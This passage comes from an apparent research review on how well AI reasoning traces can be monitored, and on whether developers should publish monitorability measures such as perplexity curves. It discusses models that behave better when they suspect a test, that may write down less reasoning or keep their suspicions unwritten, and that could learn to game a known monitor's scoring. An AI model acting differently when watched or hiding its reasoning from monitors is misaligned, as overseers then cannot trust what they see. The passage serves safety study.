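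Psychologists have studied a comparable situation in people, which they call *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone else. Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants some of a test-taker's answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the rest, repeating this for several test-takers. Participants who were told before seeing the answers that they would have to justify their predictions formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted more accurately and had more realistic confidence than those who did not have to justify anything. Participants who were told only after seeing the answers did not benefit in these ways. The early warning had apparently changed how people took in the evidence, not just how they described their conclusions.

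This is reactivity again, but it was helpful, and it supports the suggestion by Russo and colleagues that an audience makes people try harder. OpenAI's agents instead showed less reasoning in their traces, which could mean that they reasoned less, or that they reasoned as much and wrote down less of it. Only the second would be concealment. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the agents' results got worse along with their traces.

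Accountability doesn't always improve people's thinking, either. In an earlier experiment, Tetlock (1983) found that people who knew the political views of the person they would answer to tended to shift their stated opinions toward those views. They thought in more complex ways mainly when they didn't know those views. If the comparison holds for models at all, the monitor's preferences matter more than the fact of being monitored. A model trained against one particular monitor has in effect learned what that monitor flags, which is another reason to keep the monitor's judgments out of the training reward.

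If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, researchers will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use and have fewer bad runs with which to test a monitor. If only three runs in a set of 100 involve cheating, the measured detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. OpenAI acknowledges both problems and suggests relying more on evaluations that don't involve misbehavior, but nobody knows how well these predict whether a monitor would catch a real case.

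When a model writes down its suspicion, researchers at least know to interpret the result cautiously. But a model can also be suspicious without writing it down, as sometimes happened in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and a count based on traces would then be too low.

### Should developers publish monitorability measures?

If monitorability is declining, outsiders need a way to see how fast. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to weigh how their decisions affect monitorability. Taylor, introducing AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, lists three recommendations: measure changes in the properties that oversight depends on, work to preserve them, and invest in fallbacks. Redwood Research has called for companies to publish figures for one such property, opaque serial depth.

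In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) publicly released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite, together with the scoring code, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses them to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, chosen partly because it is of similar size and exposes its full reasoning.

Other proposals concern perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that better perplexity reliably goes with better unwritten reasoning, and argues that every leading developer should publish how the two are related in its own models, as OpenAI has done. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that companies adopt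 common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

The most obvious objection to publishing these figures is commercial. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki conceding that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this drawback. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in response, so both companies have disclosed at least this much despite the objection.

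Another objection is that perplexity measures the wrong thing. Kaplan supports sharing it but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's November study found can increase a model's control over its traces. Two companies could report the same perplexity even if one company's model is much harder to monitor than the other's.

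Monitorability scores are more direct but harder to compare. They depend on the monitor, the tasks, the amount of reasoning and the rules for discarding problems, so a company could improve its published score by choosing a stronger monitor. Outsiders often can't check the result, because many developers don't let them read full traces. Once a score is public, companies also have a reason to train their models to improve it. This training would be welcome if it made traces more informative in general, but harmful if models learned to write phrases that score well on a known test.

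A company also can't publish results on something no one has thought to measure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more control over its traces than any current model, and that nobody noticed this when it was released because the benchmark did not yet exist.
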